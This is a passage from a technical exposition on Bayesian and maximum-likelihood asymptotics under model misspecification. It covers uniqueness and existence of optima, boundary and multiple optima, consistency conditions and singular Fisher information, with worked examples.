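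Convexity is the most useful way to prove uniqueness. If L is strictly convex on a convex set W, it has at most one minimiser, because the midpoint of two minimisers would have a lower loss. Brunel instead assumes that L is convex with a positive definite Hessian at w0, which also suffices. If there were a second minimiser, L would be constant on the segment joining it to w0, so the curvature at w0 in that direction would be zero.

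Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models*, apply convexity to location models p(x|w) = f(x − w). If f is symmetric with a strictly concave logarithm and q is symmetric around μ, then μ is the only optimum, whatever the shape of q. The Gaussian density meets this condition, but the logarithm of the Cauchy density is convex in the tails, so two optima can arise.

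For exponential families, uniqueness reduces to matching moments. Write

p(x|w) = h(x) exp(wᵀt(x) − A(w)),

where t(x) is a vector of statistics and A(w) normalises the density. Then

L(w) = A(w) − wᵀE_q[t(X)] + constant.

The gradient of A is the mean of t(X) under p(·|w), so ∇L is zero exactly when t(X) has the same mean under the model and q. The Hessian of L is the covariance matrix of t(X) under the model, which does not involve q. If no nontrivial linear combination of the statistics is constant, this matrix is positive definite and at most one parameter matches the means. The best Gaussian therefore has the mean and variance of q, and the best Poisson distribution has the mean of q, even if the variance of q is three times its mean. Berk (1970) also finds that exponential models are well behaved under mild assumptions.

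The argument works only if the parameter w ranges over a convex set. If the model is restricted to a curve inside an exponential family, L can have several minima along the curve, as in Bunke and Milhaud's example below.

Uniqueness can also follow from convexity of the set of densities. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider mixtures in which the distribution F of the component centres can be any distribution on a fixed interval. The average of two such mixtures is also such a mixture. Since −log is strictly convex, the average of two distinct optimal densities would have a lower loss than either. The optimal density is therefore unique wherever q has mass, and F is unique too if different choices of F give densities that differ with positive probability under q. The argument fails for mixtures with a fixed number of components, since averaging two mixtures of two components usually gives a mixture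 of four.

### Existence on unbounded parameter spaces

A continuous L on a closed and bounded W has a minimiser. On an unbounded W, the loss may keep falling as ‖w‖ grows. For example, if a coin never lands heads and w is the log-odds of heads, which can be any real number, the expected log loss is log(1 + eʷ). This approaches zero as w → −∞ but never reaches it, so W0 is empty. If the parameter is instead the probability of heads, in [0, 1], the loss has a minimiser at the boundary point 0.

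Bunke and Milhaud rule out such cases using the affinity ρ(w) = ∫ √(p(x|w) q(x)) dx, which measures how much the two densities overlap. By Jensen's inequality,

KL(q‖p(·|w)) ≥ −2 log ρ(w).

They assume that ρ(w) is at most a constant times |w|^(−b) for some b > 0. The divergence then goes to infinity with |w|, so it is enough to look for a minimum in a bounded region. For a Gaussian model with parameters μ and log σ², their conditions hold if q has a positive density and a finite second moment. They also settle the case of the Cauchy model with unknown centre and scale, which Berk left open in 1970. Under conditions on the density and tails of q, optima exist, and there is only one if q is symmetric and strictly unimodal.

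For the Gaussian model, L is finite only if q has a finite second moment. If q is a Cauchy distribution, the average of (x − μ)² is infinite, so L is infinite at every parameter and has no unique minimiser.

### Optima on the boundary

*Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) lists among the assumptions for a Gaussian limit under misspecification that the parameter set is open, so it contains no boundary points. If W includes its boundary and w0 lies there, the limit depends on whether the gradient of L at w0 is zero.

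For unit-variance Gaussians with mean w between 0 and 10 and a uniform prior on w, the posterior after n observations is a Gaussian centred at the sample mean x̄ with variance 1/n, truncated to [0, 10].

| True distribution | w0 | Slope of L at w0 | Posterior for large n | Growth of free energy beyond the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 1) | 1 | 0 | Gaussian, width 1/√n | ½ log n |
| N(0, 1) | 0 | 0 | Truncated Gaussian, width about 1/√n | ½ log n |
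| N(−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | Exponential, width 1/n | log n |

In the middle row, the shape of the truncated Gaussian depends on x̄ however large n is, because x̄ and the width shrink at the same rate. In the last row, the loss rises linearly from 0, so at n = 100 the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for an interior optimum.

Brunel proves multi-parameter versions of these limits for convex log losses. If the gradient is zero, the limit is a Gaussian conditioned on the directions that lead from w0 into W. If the gradient is nonzero, the posterior can have width 1/√n in directions along the boundary but has width 1/n in directions that leave it. On a curved boundary, the parts along and away from the boundary are not independent.

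The prior can also affect the posterior's limit. Brunel assumes that the prior density is positive and well behaved at w0, whereas Bochkina and Green (2014), in *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models*, allow it to be zero or infinite there. Their motivating problem is emission tomography, a form of medical imaging where the unknown parameters are the concentrations of a radioactive tracer at each pixel. These cannot be negative, but many may be exactly zero. If the prior density behaves like w^(α−1) near zero and the loss has a positive slope there, the limit is a Gamma distribution with shape α. If the slope is zero, the limiting density is proportional to the truncated Gaussian density times w^(α−1).

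For the coin that never lands heads, a prior proportional to w^(α−1) near zero gives a posterior approximately proportional to w^(α−1) e^(−nw) after n tails. The posterior mean is therefore about α/n, and the free energy grows like α log n. A uniform prior has α = 1, which gives the log n found earlier. With α = ½, BIC's ½ log n happens to be correct.

### Symmetric copies and continuous families of optima

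If L has several minimisers, the posterior still concentrates near W0 under fairly general conditions. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved this but also gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any limiting distribution over W0. Bunke and Milhaud strengthen the concentration result by showing that, for any p > 0, the posterior average of the pth power of the distance to W0 tends to zero with probability one. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) extends concentration to learners that choose actions as the data arrive. The result requires every parameter outside the optimal set to fit worse by a positive margin, whatever actions the learner takes.

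How the posterior behaves on W0 depends on why W0 has more than one element. In the easiest case, W0 consists of a finite number of symmetric copies. For example, in a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians with weights a and 1 − a and centres b and c, the parameters (a, b, c) and (1 − a, c, b) give the same distribution. Every q then has at least two optimal parameters, unless the swap leaves the optimum unchanged. Watanabe remarks that in the misspecified regular case the posterior has the same form near each copy, so we can treat w0 as unique without loss of generality.

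We can require b < c and renormalise the prior. If the prior is symmetric, this doubles its density on the remaining half, and the term −log φ(w0) in the free energy falls by log 2. Integrating over both halves with the original prior gives the same free energy, because the two halves contribute equally. The constraint also leaves predictions unchanged, but it changes parameter averages. Without it, the posterior mean of b is the midpoint of the two centres, which describes neither component.

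Watanabe warns that this kind of non-identifiability strongly affects learning when q is realisable and singular. For instance, if q is a single standard Gaussian, every parameter with a = 1 and b = 0 is optimal for any c. Requiring b < c still leaves a half-line of optima.

A continuum of optima like this one makes the Hessian singular, because L is constant along it, and the asymptotic formula for the free energy must then use the general learning coefficient. All points of the continuum give the same distribution if q is realisable, but they can give different ones otherwise. For example, let the model consist of two-dimensional Gaussians with identity covariance and mean (cos w, sin w), and let q be the standard Gaussian. Every angle w is then equally good. The log-likelihood depends on w only through n times the inner product of the sample mean and (cos w, sin w), so the posterior concentrates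 around the direction of the sample mean, a direction that is pure noise and would change with a new sample.

### A model with two optimal distributions

Bunke and Milhaud analyse a model with two optima that give different distributions. The truth is N(0, σ²), and the model is N(w, a + bw²), so the variance depends on the mean. If 0 < a < σ² and b > a/(σ² − a), there are two optima, at plus and minus

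√(bσ² − ba − a) / b.

With σ² = 2, a = ½ and b = 1, the model is N(w, ½ + w²) and the optima are 1 and −1. The derivative of the expected loss is

L′(w) = w(w² − 1) / (½ + w²)²,

which confirms this. The second derivative is 8/9 at both optima, so each would be regular on its own. The loss is 2.122 at both optima and 2.572 at the local maximum w = 0 between them.

The two optimal distributions are N(1, 3/2) and N(−1, 3/2). For one observation x, the difference between their log densities is

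[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 3 = 4x/3.

With a symmetric prior, the log posterior odds of the region near 1 against the region near −1 are therefore about (4/3)S, where S is the sum of the data. Since S has mean zero and variance 2n, the log odds have a standard deviation of about 1.89√n.

At n = 100 this is 18.9. One optimum has more than 99% of the posterior probability when the absolute value of the log odds exceeds log 99, or about 4.6. That happens in about 81% of samples at n = 100 and about 98% at n = 10,000. A statistician who looks only at the posterior would usually conclude that the data had ruled out one of the two values, although both are equally good.

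The favoured optimum also changes as data accumulate, because S is a random walk that crosses zero infinitely often. Bunke and Milhaud prove that, with probability one, every mixture of point masses at 1 and −1 is a limit of the posterior along some subsequence of sample sizes. At any given large n, the posterior is close to a point mass at 1 with probability near ½ and close to a point mass at −1 otherwise.

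The maximum likelihood estimate has the same sign as S. It jumps between neighbourhoods of the two optima, but its distance to the nearer optimum tends to zero with probability one. The posterior mode behaves the same way.

The posterior mean does not converge. It is roughly tanh(2S/3), and S returns near any given value infinitely often, so with probability one every point of [−1, 1] is the limit of some subsequence of posterior means. When S is close to zero, the posterior mean is close to the worst parameter in the interval. This becomes rarer as n grows, so the distance from the posterior mean to the nearer optimum still tends to zero in probability. In the paper's terms, the posterior mean is weakly but not strongly consistent.

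### Near ties

Exact ties are rare, but a near tie has the same effect until n is large enough for the difference to outweigh the noise. Suppose the true mean in Bunke and Milhaud's example is 0.05 instead of 0. The mean of the log odds is then about 0.067n, and the standard deviation is 1.89√n. At n = 100 these are 6.7 and 18.9, so which optimum gets more of the posterior mass still depends largely on noise. The two are about equal at n = 800, and at n = 10,000 the mean is 3.5 times the standard deviation.

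The effect can also occur with discrete parameters. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses a model with only two coins, whose probabilities of heads are 0.2 and 0.8, when the true probability is ½ or within order 1/√n of it. Each head adds log 4 to the log odds in favour of the 0.8 coin, and each tail subtracts log 4. After 100 flips of a fair coin, one of the two coins in the model has more than 99% of the posterior in about 76% of samples.

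Model selection can fail in the same way when each optimum belongs to a separate model. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents cases in macroeconomics and neuroscience where one model receives nearly all the posterior probability although the models differ little on other measures of fit. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) uses the behaviour of models that are almost equally wrong to explain why Bayesian methods often assign spuriously high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees.

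We can look for near ties by minimising L_n from many starting points and comparing the fitted distributions. Parameters that give the same distribution are copies. If two minima give different distributions, compute log p(Xi|w1) − log p(Xi|w2) for each observation. If the sum of these differences is less in absolute value than about 2√n times their standard deviation, the data do not clearly show which minimum has the lower expected log loss, even if the posterior odds are enormous.

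### The free energy with several optimal distributions

Different optimal distributions also violate the noise bound that Watanabe's expansions require, which is that the mean square of the extra loss f is at most a constant times its mean. In the example above, the extra loss from using −1 in place of 1 is f = 4x/3, which has mean zero but mean square 32/9, so no constant satisfies the bound.

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, derive the free energy for this case. They assume that W is compact, that there are finitely many optimal distributions, and that W splits into parts, each containing one optimal distribution and satisfying the noise bound. The marginal likelihood is then a sum with one term for each part. If wᵢ is an optimal parameter in part i, its term contains the factor exp(−n L_n(wᵢ)), and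 by the central limit theorem n L_n(wᵢ) equals n L(w0) minus √n times a variable ξᵢ that is approximately Gaussian with mean zero. The largest term dominates the sum. Averaging over samples gives

E[F_n] = n L(w0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1),

where μ is the expected maximum of the limiting Gaussian variables. The numbers λ̂ and m̂ are averages of the learning coefficients and multiplicities of the parts, weighted by the probability that each part's optimum fits the sample best. For two optimal distributions,

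μ = √(V/(2π)),

where V is the variance under q of log p(X|w1) − log p(X|w2).

Bunke and Milhaud's example, with w between −10 and 10, provides a direct check of the formula. The empirical losses at the two optima satisfy n L_n(±1) = C_n ∓ (2/3)S, where C_n has mean n L(w0), so the smaller of the two is C_n − (2/3)|S|. The mean of |S| is about √(4n/π), so the expected reduction is about 0.752√n, which matches the formula with V = 32/9. This reduction is 7.5 at n = 100 and 75 at n = 10,000, while the usual ½ log n is 2.3 and 4.6.

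For each sample, Z_n is the sum of two ordinary Laplace approximations, so F_n still equals the leading terms of BIC, n L_n(ŵ) + ½ log n, plus a term bounded in probability. The √n term appears when we replace the fitted loss L_n(ŵ) by L(w0). In the regular case, this replacement changes the average of F_n by only a bounded amount.

Nagayasu and Watanabe test the formula on a regression whose true curve rises, stays flat and then falls symmetrically. The model is a single sigmoid, which can follow the rise or the fall but not both, so it has two optima. For sample sizes from 100 to 600, the gap between the simulated average free energy and the formula without its bounded term stays roughly constant, as the theory predicts. (The prior printed in the paper covers only positive slopes and would exclude one optimum, presumably a misprint.)

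For prediction, they assume that E[G_n] has an asymptotic expansion and take the difference of successive free energies:

E[G_n] = L(w0) − μ/(2√n) + o(1/√n)

The average loss therefore rises towards L(w0) as n grows, whereas in the regular case it falls. In the example it is about 2.08 at n = 100 and 2.12 at n = 10,000. The loss is lower at small n because in some samples the posterior remains split between the two optima. An equal mixture of N(1, 3/2) and N(−1, 3/2) has a loss of 1.78, compared with 2.12 for either component. The probability of a split posterior shrinks like 1/√n, which gives the order in the formula. Nagayasu and Watanabe instead attribute the lower loss to the posterior moving towards whichever optimum fits the sample better. That accounts for the free energy, but it cannot reduce the loss on new data, which is the same at both optima.

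## Checking that the empirical minimiser and the posterior converge

Even if L has exactly one minimiser, the minimiser of L_n can stay far from it for every n. The law of large numbers gives L_n(w) → L(w) at each fixed w, but finding ŵ means comparing L_n at all parameters, and the places where L_n is still inaccurate can move as n grows. A sequence of functions without any data is enough to show this. For w on the real line, let

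L_n(w) = −1 if n < w < n + 1, and L_n(w) = min(w², 1) otherwise.

Each fixed w lies in the dip for at most one n, so L_n(w) tends to L(w) = min(w², 1), whose only minimiser is 0. But L_n is lowest in the dip, so its minimisers tend to infinity. Conditions 3 and 7 exclude this, and checking them requires some control of L_n over the whole parameter space at once.

### Uniform convergence and separation

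Two properties together guarantee that ŵ tends to w0. The first is uniform convergence, which means that the largest value of |L_n(w) − L(w)| over W tends to zero. The second is separation, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that L(w) ≥ L(w0) + δ whenever |w − w0| ≥ ε.

The proof takes one line. Fix ε, and let n be large enough that |L_n − L| < δ/2 everywhere. Then

L(ŵ) < L_n(ŵ) + δ/2 ≤ L_n(w0) + δ/2 < L(w0) + δ,

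so ŵ lies within ε of w0.

In the dip example, the largest difference between L_n and L is 2 for every n, so uniform convergence fails. Separation can also fail, even when the minimiser is unique. The function L(w) = w²/(1 + w⁴) is zero only at w = 0 but approaches zero again as |w| grows. Lowering it by 2/n on the interval (n, n + 1) moves the minimiser into that interval, even though the change shrinks to zero as n grows.

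Newey and McFadden prove the same result in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* and note that it holds under slightly weaker conditions. An optimiser may stop early, provided the loss it reaches exceeds the infimum of L_n by an amount that tends to zero. Away from w0, only downward errors in L_n matter, so if the dip were a bump up to 5, the minimiser would stay at 0.

### Miller's conditions for the posterior

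Miller's Theorem 3 gives conditions under which the posterior probability of every ball around w0 tends to one. The prior must give each such ball positive probability, and L_n(w) must tend to L(w) at every w. One of the following must also hold:

1. **Gap.** L is continuous at w0, and for every ε > 0 the infimum of L_n over |w − w0| ≥ ε has a limit inferior greater than L(w0).
2. **Compact set.** Some compact set K has w0 in its interior, L(w) > L(w0) at every other point of K, and the L_n are equicontinuous on K. Outside K, the infimum of L_n has a limit inferior greater than L(w0).
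3. **Convexity.** Every L_n is convex and w0 is an interior point. Either w0 is the only minimiser of L, or L is differentiable near w0 with zero gradient and a positive definite Hessian at w0.

(Equicontinuous means that for every ε > 0 there is one distance δ, the same for all n, such that moving w by less than δ changes L_n by less than ε.)

The compact-set and convexity conditions each imply the gap condition. Uniform convergence and separation together also imply it if L is continuous at w0. The gap condition also makes ŵ converge to w0, if ŵ exists, because L_n(w0) tends to L(w0) while L_n stays above L(w0) by a fixed margin outside the ball.

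For the posterior, suppose that L_n ≥ L(w0) + δ outside a ball around w0 for all large n. The region outside the ball then contributes at most exp(−n(L(w0) + δ)) to Z_n. By continuity, L is below L(w0) + δ/2 on some smaller ball B, which has positive prior probability. At each w in B, exp(n(L(w0) + δ/2 − L_n(w))) tends to infinity, so by Fatou's lemma its integral over B against the prior does too. For large n, Z_n is therefore at least exp(−n(L(w0) + δ/2)), and the region outside the ball has posterior probability at most exp(−nδ/2). Miller's proof has the same structure as the proof of Schwartz's 1965 theorem on posterior consistency. It uses no derivatives, so the posterior concentrates at w0 even if J is singular.

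### Compact parameter spaces

Wald's 1949 conditions for the maximum likelihood estimate rely on compactness. If W is compact and L is continuous with a single minimiser w0, separation follows because L attains its minimum over the compact set of points at least ε from w0. Uniform convergence still has to be shown. Newey and McFadden's version assumes independent data, a log loss that is continuous at each w with probability one, and a function D(x) with finite mean under q such that |log p(x|w)| ≤ D(x) for every w in W.

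A Lipschitz bound is often easier to check. Suppose that |log p(x|w) − log p(x|w′)| ≤ M(x)|w − w′|, where M has finite mean. Then L_n is Lipschitz with constant (1/n) Σ M(Xi), which converges and is therefore bounded, so the L_n are equicontinuous with probability one. For the Cauchy family with unknown centre, the derivative of the log loss is at most 1 in absolute value, so M(x) = 1 works. We can then bound the error on [−7, 7] using a grid of 281 points spaced 0.05 apart. By the law of large numbers, L_n is within 0.05 of L at all 281 points once n is large enough. Every w is within 0.025 of a grid point, so L_n is then within 0.1 of L on the whole interval.

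The bound D(x) can have a finite mean even when the data do not. With unknown centre and scale, the Cauchy log loss grows only like log(1 + x²), which has a finite mean under a Cauchy distribution. If we fit a unit-variance Gaussian with unknown mean to standard Cauchy data, the loss grows like x² and no D with a finite mean exists. The estimate is the sample mean x̄, which has a standard Cauchy distribution for every n, so |x̄| > 1 with probability 1/2. Miller uses this example to show that a posterior can become narrow without converging.

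Subtracting L_n(w0) from L_n(w) does not change the minimiser, and Newey and McFadden point out that it sometimes weakens the moment conditions. In the unit-variance Gaussian model, for example, the x² terms cancel and leave a function linear in x, so a finite mean is enough even if q has infinite variance.

### Bounds outside a compact set

Assuming compactness requires known bounds on the parameter, a requirement that Newey and McFadden say people often ignore in practice. Alternatively, one can prove that parameters outside some compact set K fit badly, then apply the argument above inside K.

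Suppose the model is the Cauchy family with unknown centre w anywhere on the real line, and the data are standard Cauchy, so w0 = 0. Apart from the constant log π, the loss of an observation x is log(1 + (x − w)²), and its mean at w = 0 is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. The distribution q puts probability 1/2 on [−1, 1], so for large n at least 40% of the observations lie there. If |w| ≥ 7, each of those observations is at least 6 away from w. Since log(1 + (x − w)²) is never negative, the average loss is then at least 0.4 log 37, or about 1.444. This exceeds 1.386, so K = [−7, 7] satisfies the compact-set condition. The convexity condition does not apply here because the loss is not convex.

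For misspecified models on unbounded spaces, Bunke and Milhaud use the affinity bound from the previous section for this purpose. Under their conditions, the posterior mode also approaches W0 with probability one, even if W0 has more than one element.

### Convex losses

A convex function that rises on every side of w0 cannot come back down further away. Pointwise convergence of convex functions also implies uniform convergence on compact sets inside the domain, so no equicontinuity assumption is needed.

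Suppose that w0 is the only minimiser of L, and take a small sphere around it. L exceeds L(w0) by some g > 0 on the sphere, so for large n, L_n exceeds L_n(w0) by at least g/2 there. Let w be any point outside, and let v = (1 − t)w0 + tw be the point where the segment from w0 to w crosses the sphere. By convexity L_n(v) ≤ (1 − t)L_n(w0) + tL_n(w), which rearranges to

L_n(w) − L_n(w0) ≥ (L_n(v) − L_n(w0))/t ≥ g/(2t) > g/2.

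Every minimiser therefore lies inside the sphere, and at least one exists.

Newey and McFadden apply this to probit regression, where a binary outcome equals 1 with probability Φ(xᵀw) and Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The log loss is convex in w and the optimum is unique when E[xxᵀ] is invertible, so the coefficients need no bounds. Their theorem guarantees only that ŵ exists with probability tending to one. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.1 and w is the log-odds, about 12% of samples of 20 flips contain no heads, and L_n then has no minimiser. With 100 flips, this happens in about 0.003% of samples.

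Brunel's theorem for log-concave posteriors extends the convexity argument to the Gaussian limit, even when the individual losses have kinks. The gradient does not exist at a kink, so Brunel uses a subgradient, the slope of any line or plane that touches the convex function there and never rises above it. Let U_i be a subgradient of the loss of observation i at w0, and let Y_n = (1/√n) Σ U_i. If w0 is an interior point, the posterior distribution of √n(w − w0) approaches a Gaussian with mean −J⁻¹Y_n and covariance J⁻¹.

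For the double exponential density ½ exp(−|x − w|) with w0 = 0, U_i is −1 for a positive observation and +1 for a negative one, and J = 1. If 55 of 100 observations are positive, then Y_n = −1 and the posterior is roughly Gaussian with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. This calculation uses only the signs of the observations. Brunel's theorem gives convergence in probability, which is weaker than Miller's convergence with probability one.

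### Tests instead of a gap in the loss

Van der Vaart's theorem in *Bayes Procedures* replaces the gap in L_n with uniformly consistent tests of w0 against parameters at least ε away. Its proof uses an identity that holds when q = p(·|w0). Let A be the set of distant parameters, and write E_w for the average over samples from p(·|w). Then

E_{w0}[(1 − T_n) ∫_A φ(w) ∏ p(Xi|w)/p(Xi|w0) dw] = ∫_A φ(w) E_w[1 − T_n] dw.

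Averaging a likelihood ratio under w0 turns it into a probability under w, so the posterior weight of A is small if the test rarely accepts w0 when the data come from a parameter in A. This holds even if the likelihood is very large at some points of A, and the test need not use the likelihood.

Such tests exist whenever some estimator is uniformly consistent, meaning that for every ε, the probability of an error larger than ε tends to zero at the same rate for all parameters. The test rejects w0 when the estimate is at least ε/2 away from it. For real-valued data, Lemma 10.4 constructs such an estimator by choosing the w whose distribution function F_w is closest to the empirical distribution function in maximum distance. By the triangle inequality, the chosen F_w is within about twice the sampling error of the true distribution function, and that error tends to zero uniformly over all distributions.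 The estimator is therefore uniformly consistent if, for every ε, parameters more than ε apart have distribution functions that differ by at least some fixed amount.

Lemma 10.6 applies when different parameters give different distributions and p(·|w) varies continuously with w in total variation distance. If W is compact, the required tests then exist. If W is a countable union of compact sets, as Euclidean space is, uniformly consistent estimators exist on every compact subset, so it is enough to find tests for a single radius ε, which may be large. As with the Cauchy centre, the only extra work is to handle parameters far from the true one.

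An older theorem by Doob has even weaker assumptions. If the model is identifiable, the posterior concentrates at the true parameter, except when that parameter lies in a set of prior probability zero. The theorem does not identify that set, so it cannot confirm convergence at a particular w0. Doob's theorem and the identity above both require q to be realisable. Miller notes that Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the testing approach to misspecified models in 2012.

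### When the posterior converges but the minimiser does not

The gap condition involves the prior only near w0, so it has to exclude anything that could attract the posterior under some prior. In the dip example, whether the posterior follows the dip depends on the tails of the prior. The dip multiplies the prior probability of (n, n + 1) by eⁿ. A standard Gaussian prior gives that interval a probability of order exp(−n²/2)/n, so the product tends to zero, but a standard Cauchy prior gives it a probability of about 1/(πn²), so the product tends to infinity.

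| n | Posterior probability of the dip, Gaussian prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.00014 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.997 |

Under the Gaussian prior the posterior concentrates at 0, although ŵ runs to infinity. Convergence of the empirical minimiser, together with the gap that usually delivers it, is therefore sufficient for the posterior result but not necessary. (A double exponential prior, ½ exp(−|w|), is not thin enough. The dip's contribution to Z_n stays near 0.32 while the contribution from around 0 shrinks like 1/√n.)

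The formulas still fail if we use the wrong minimiser. With the Gaussian prior and n = 10, the free energy is about 1.52. If ŵ is in the dip, the leading terms of BIC give −10 + ½ log 10, or about −8.85. Laplace's method around the local minimum at 0 gives ½ log 20, or about 1.50.

### The unbounded likelihood of a Gaussian mixture

Something similar happens in a common model. The likelihood of the earlier mixture, with one free mean and variance, was unbounded, and so is that of a mixture of two Gaussians in which the weight, both means and both variances are free. If one component is centred at X1 with standard deviation σ and the other parameters stay fixed, then

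n L_n(w) ≤ log σ + constant,

which tends to −∞ as σ → 0. For every n, L_n has no minimiser, even if q belongs to the model and L has a unique minimiser apart from swapping the components. The law of large numbers holds at each fixed w, but Wald's conditions fail because no D(x) can bound losses that are unbounded below at every x.

The spike exists at every n, but it is harder to find in larger samples because it must be narrower to fit better than the true parameters. For example, if the true distribution q is an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(3, 1), we can fit it with a spike of standard deviation σ and a broad Gaussian that has the mean and variance of q. With n = 100 and weight 0.01 on the spike, this fit is better on average than the true parameters once σ is below about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which an optimiser can easily reach. With n = 1,000 and weight 0.001, σ must be below about 10⁻³⁰.

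If q has a finite variance, Wald's conditions are restored by bounding the means, bounding the variances above, and giving σ a positive lower bound. Another option is to use a local minimum. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* contrasts Wald's proof with an approach by Cramér, which uses a Taylor expansion and so needs smoothness. If w0 is regular and n is large, L_n is higher on a small sphere around w0 than at w0 itself, so it has a local minimiser inside the sphere, regardless of its values outside.

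The posterior is less sensitive to the spike because it integrates over the mean μ of the narrow component. The N(μ, σ²) density at X1 integrates to 1 over μ for every σ, so the spike adds only a bounded amount if the prior density of μ is bounded. This argument can fail for recorded data, where rounding often produces ties that have probability zero under a continuous distribution. If two observations are exactly equal, the squared density integrates to 1/(2σ√π) over μ. If the prior density of σ is also positive at zero, the integral over σ diverges and the marginal likelihood is infinite.

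### Checks on a fitted model

The simplest check here is again to minimise L_n from many starting points, which can reveal near ties. Consistency results concern the global minimum, and Newey and McFadden recommend keeping the best of the converged values. They also note that the Cauchy likelihood equations have many roots even in large samples. Mixtures also require discarding solutions where a variance collapses towards zero.

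A posterior can be asymptotically Gaussian and still have several modes at large sample sizes. Xu and Campbell (2021), in *The computational asymptotics of Gaussian variational inference and the Laplace approximation*, construct an example with several modes at n = 10,000. Convergence in total variation allows this because the extra modes carry very little probability, but they can still trap an optimiser. Xu and Campbell also fitted a three-component Gaussian mixture to 400 points from four clusters, 100 times. The standard Laplace approximation tended to stop at local optima, while starting the optimiser from the mode of a smoothed posterior (the posterior convolved with a Gaussian) led to the best optimum in almost every run.

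Restarts cannot prove that no lower minimum exists. If 1% of starting points lead to a particular basin, 100 random starts will all miss it with probability 0.37. Agreement among restarts is also evidence about L_n, not L. In the dip example, a perfect optimiser would land in the dip every time.

One check is to split the sample in half at random and fit each half separately. In a regular model, the two estimates typically differ by about twice the standard error of the full-sample estimate, so a much larger difference suggests competing optima or heavy-tailed losses. The average loss of each fit on the other half estimates L at the fitted parameter. For the mixture with a spike, the loss on the fitting half can be arbitrarily low, but the loss on the other half is slightly above that of the true parameters.

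It also helps to plot ŵ and L_n(ŵ) against n on a logarithmic scale. A regular estimate settles down, whereas the mean of Cauchy data keeps making large jumps. Since the posterior and ŵ can behave differently, we should run a sampler from several starting points and repeat the analysis with a heavier-tailed prior. If the posterior then moves to a distant region, the original prior's tails had kept it out of that region, as in the dip example.

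These checks use a finite sample, while conditions 3 and 7 concern a limit. A second optimum with a slightly lower expected loss may become visible only at a much larger n, and a rare type of observation that would change the fit may not have occurred yet. Only an argument about the model and q, such as one based on convexity or a bound outside a compact set, can exclude these possibilities.

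## Checking that the Hessian is invertible at the optimum

Even when ŵ and the posterior both converge to w0, the rate depends on how L curves there. Condition 4 requires the Hessian J to be positive definite, so that vᵀJv > 0 for every nonzero direction v. If instead Jv = 0 for some v, the quadratic term disappears from the expansion

L(w0 + tv) − L(w0) = ½t² vᵀJv + O(t³).

If w0 is an interior minimum, the cubic term must also be zero, because otherwise the loss would fall on one side of w0. The loss therefore rises as t⁴ or more slowly. When it rises as t⁴, as in the earlier example with w⁴, n observations can distinguish two parameter values only if the values are at least about n^(−1/4) apart, instead of 1/√n.

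### Dependent scores

In the realisable case J equals the score covariance, so vᵀJv is the variance of vᵀs(x), where s is the score at w0. The score has mean zero, so this variance is zero only if vᵀs(x) = 0 with probability one. J is therefore singular exactly when the scores of the individual parameters are linearly dependent. *Observable Geometry of Singular Statistical Models* shows that the mean of every bounded function of x then has zero derivative along any v with vᵀJv = 0.

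Scores can be linearly dependent even when no parameter is redundant. Rotnitzky, Cox and colleagues give an example with missing data in *Likelihood-based inference with singular information matrix* (2000). A measurement Y is Gaussian with mean β and standard deviation σ, and the probability of observing it when Y = y is exp(H(α0 + α1(y − β)/σ)), where H is a known function. If α1 = 0, whether a value is missing does not depend on the value. The scores for β and α1 are then both constant multiples of y − β for observed values and zero for missing ones, so J is singular.

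To first order, the mean of the observed values is β + α1σH′(α0). Raising α1 and lowering β to match leaves it unchanged. Only higher-order effects separate the two parameters, and which effect is available depends on whether σ is known:

- **Known σ.** The variance of the observed values reveals α1², so the error in |α1| is of order n^(−1/4). The sign of α1 depends on the third cumulant (a measure of skewness), and for α1 this close to zero the estimated sign is no better than a coin toss. A statistician may know roughly how much to correct the sample mean without knowing in which direction.
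- **Unknown σ.** The variance no longer helps, and the third cumulant has to supply α1³. The error in α1 grows to order n^(−1/6). The estimate also becomes very sensitive to the Gaussian assumption, because the model attributes any skewness in the observed values to selective missingness.

### Rothenberg's theorem

*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) connects local identifiability, which means that no other parameter near w0 gives the same distribution, to the kind of derivative information contained in J. The theorem assumes that W is open, that all densities in the model are positive on the same set, that they and their logarithms are continuously differentiable in w, and that the Fisher information matrix is finite and continuous. The rank of this matrix must also be constant in a neighbourhood of w0. Under these assumptions, w0 is locally identifiable if and only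 if the Fisher information at w0 is nonsingular.

The constant-rank assumption matters for only one direction of the theorem. If the information is nonsingular at w0, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p(·|w0) has a strict local minimum there, so w0 is locally identifiable. For the converse, if the information has the same rank r < d at every w near w0, we can choose a continuously varying direction v(w) along which the score vanishes. Following these directions from w0 traces out a curve. The derivative of log p along the curve is v(w)ᵀ∇log p(x|w) = 0, so every parameter on it gives the same distribution.

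If the rank drops only at w0, the flat direction at w0 does not extend along a curve through nearby points. A later note on identifiability, *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), illustrates this with the model N(w², 1). Its Fisher information is 4w², which is zero at w = 0, even though no other parameter value gives a mean of zero. The note also lists earlier work that found such points in finite mixtures that reduce to one component and at the symmetric member of skewed families.

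The assumption is easy to overlook. Rothenberg's abstract mentions only "weak regularity conditions", and Dufour and Hsiao (2006) state the equivalence "subject to regularity conditions". Labouriau (2026), in *Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models*, says that consistent estimation is impossible along a direction in which the information is singular. This is correct if the rank is constant, because a curve of parameters then fits equally well. But Rotnitzky and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood estimate is consistent in identifiable models with singular information, although it converges more slowly.

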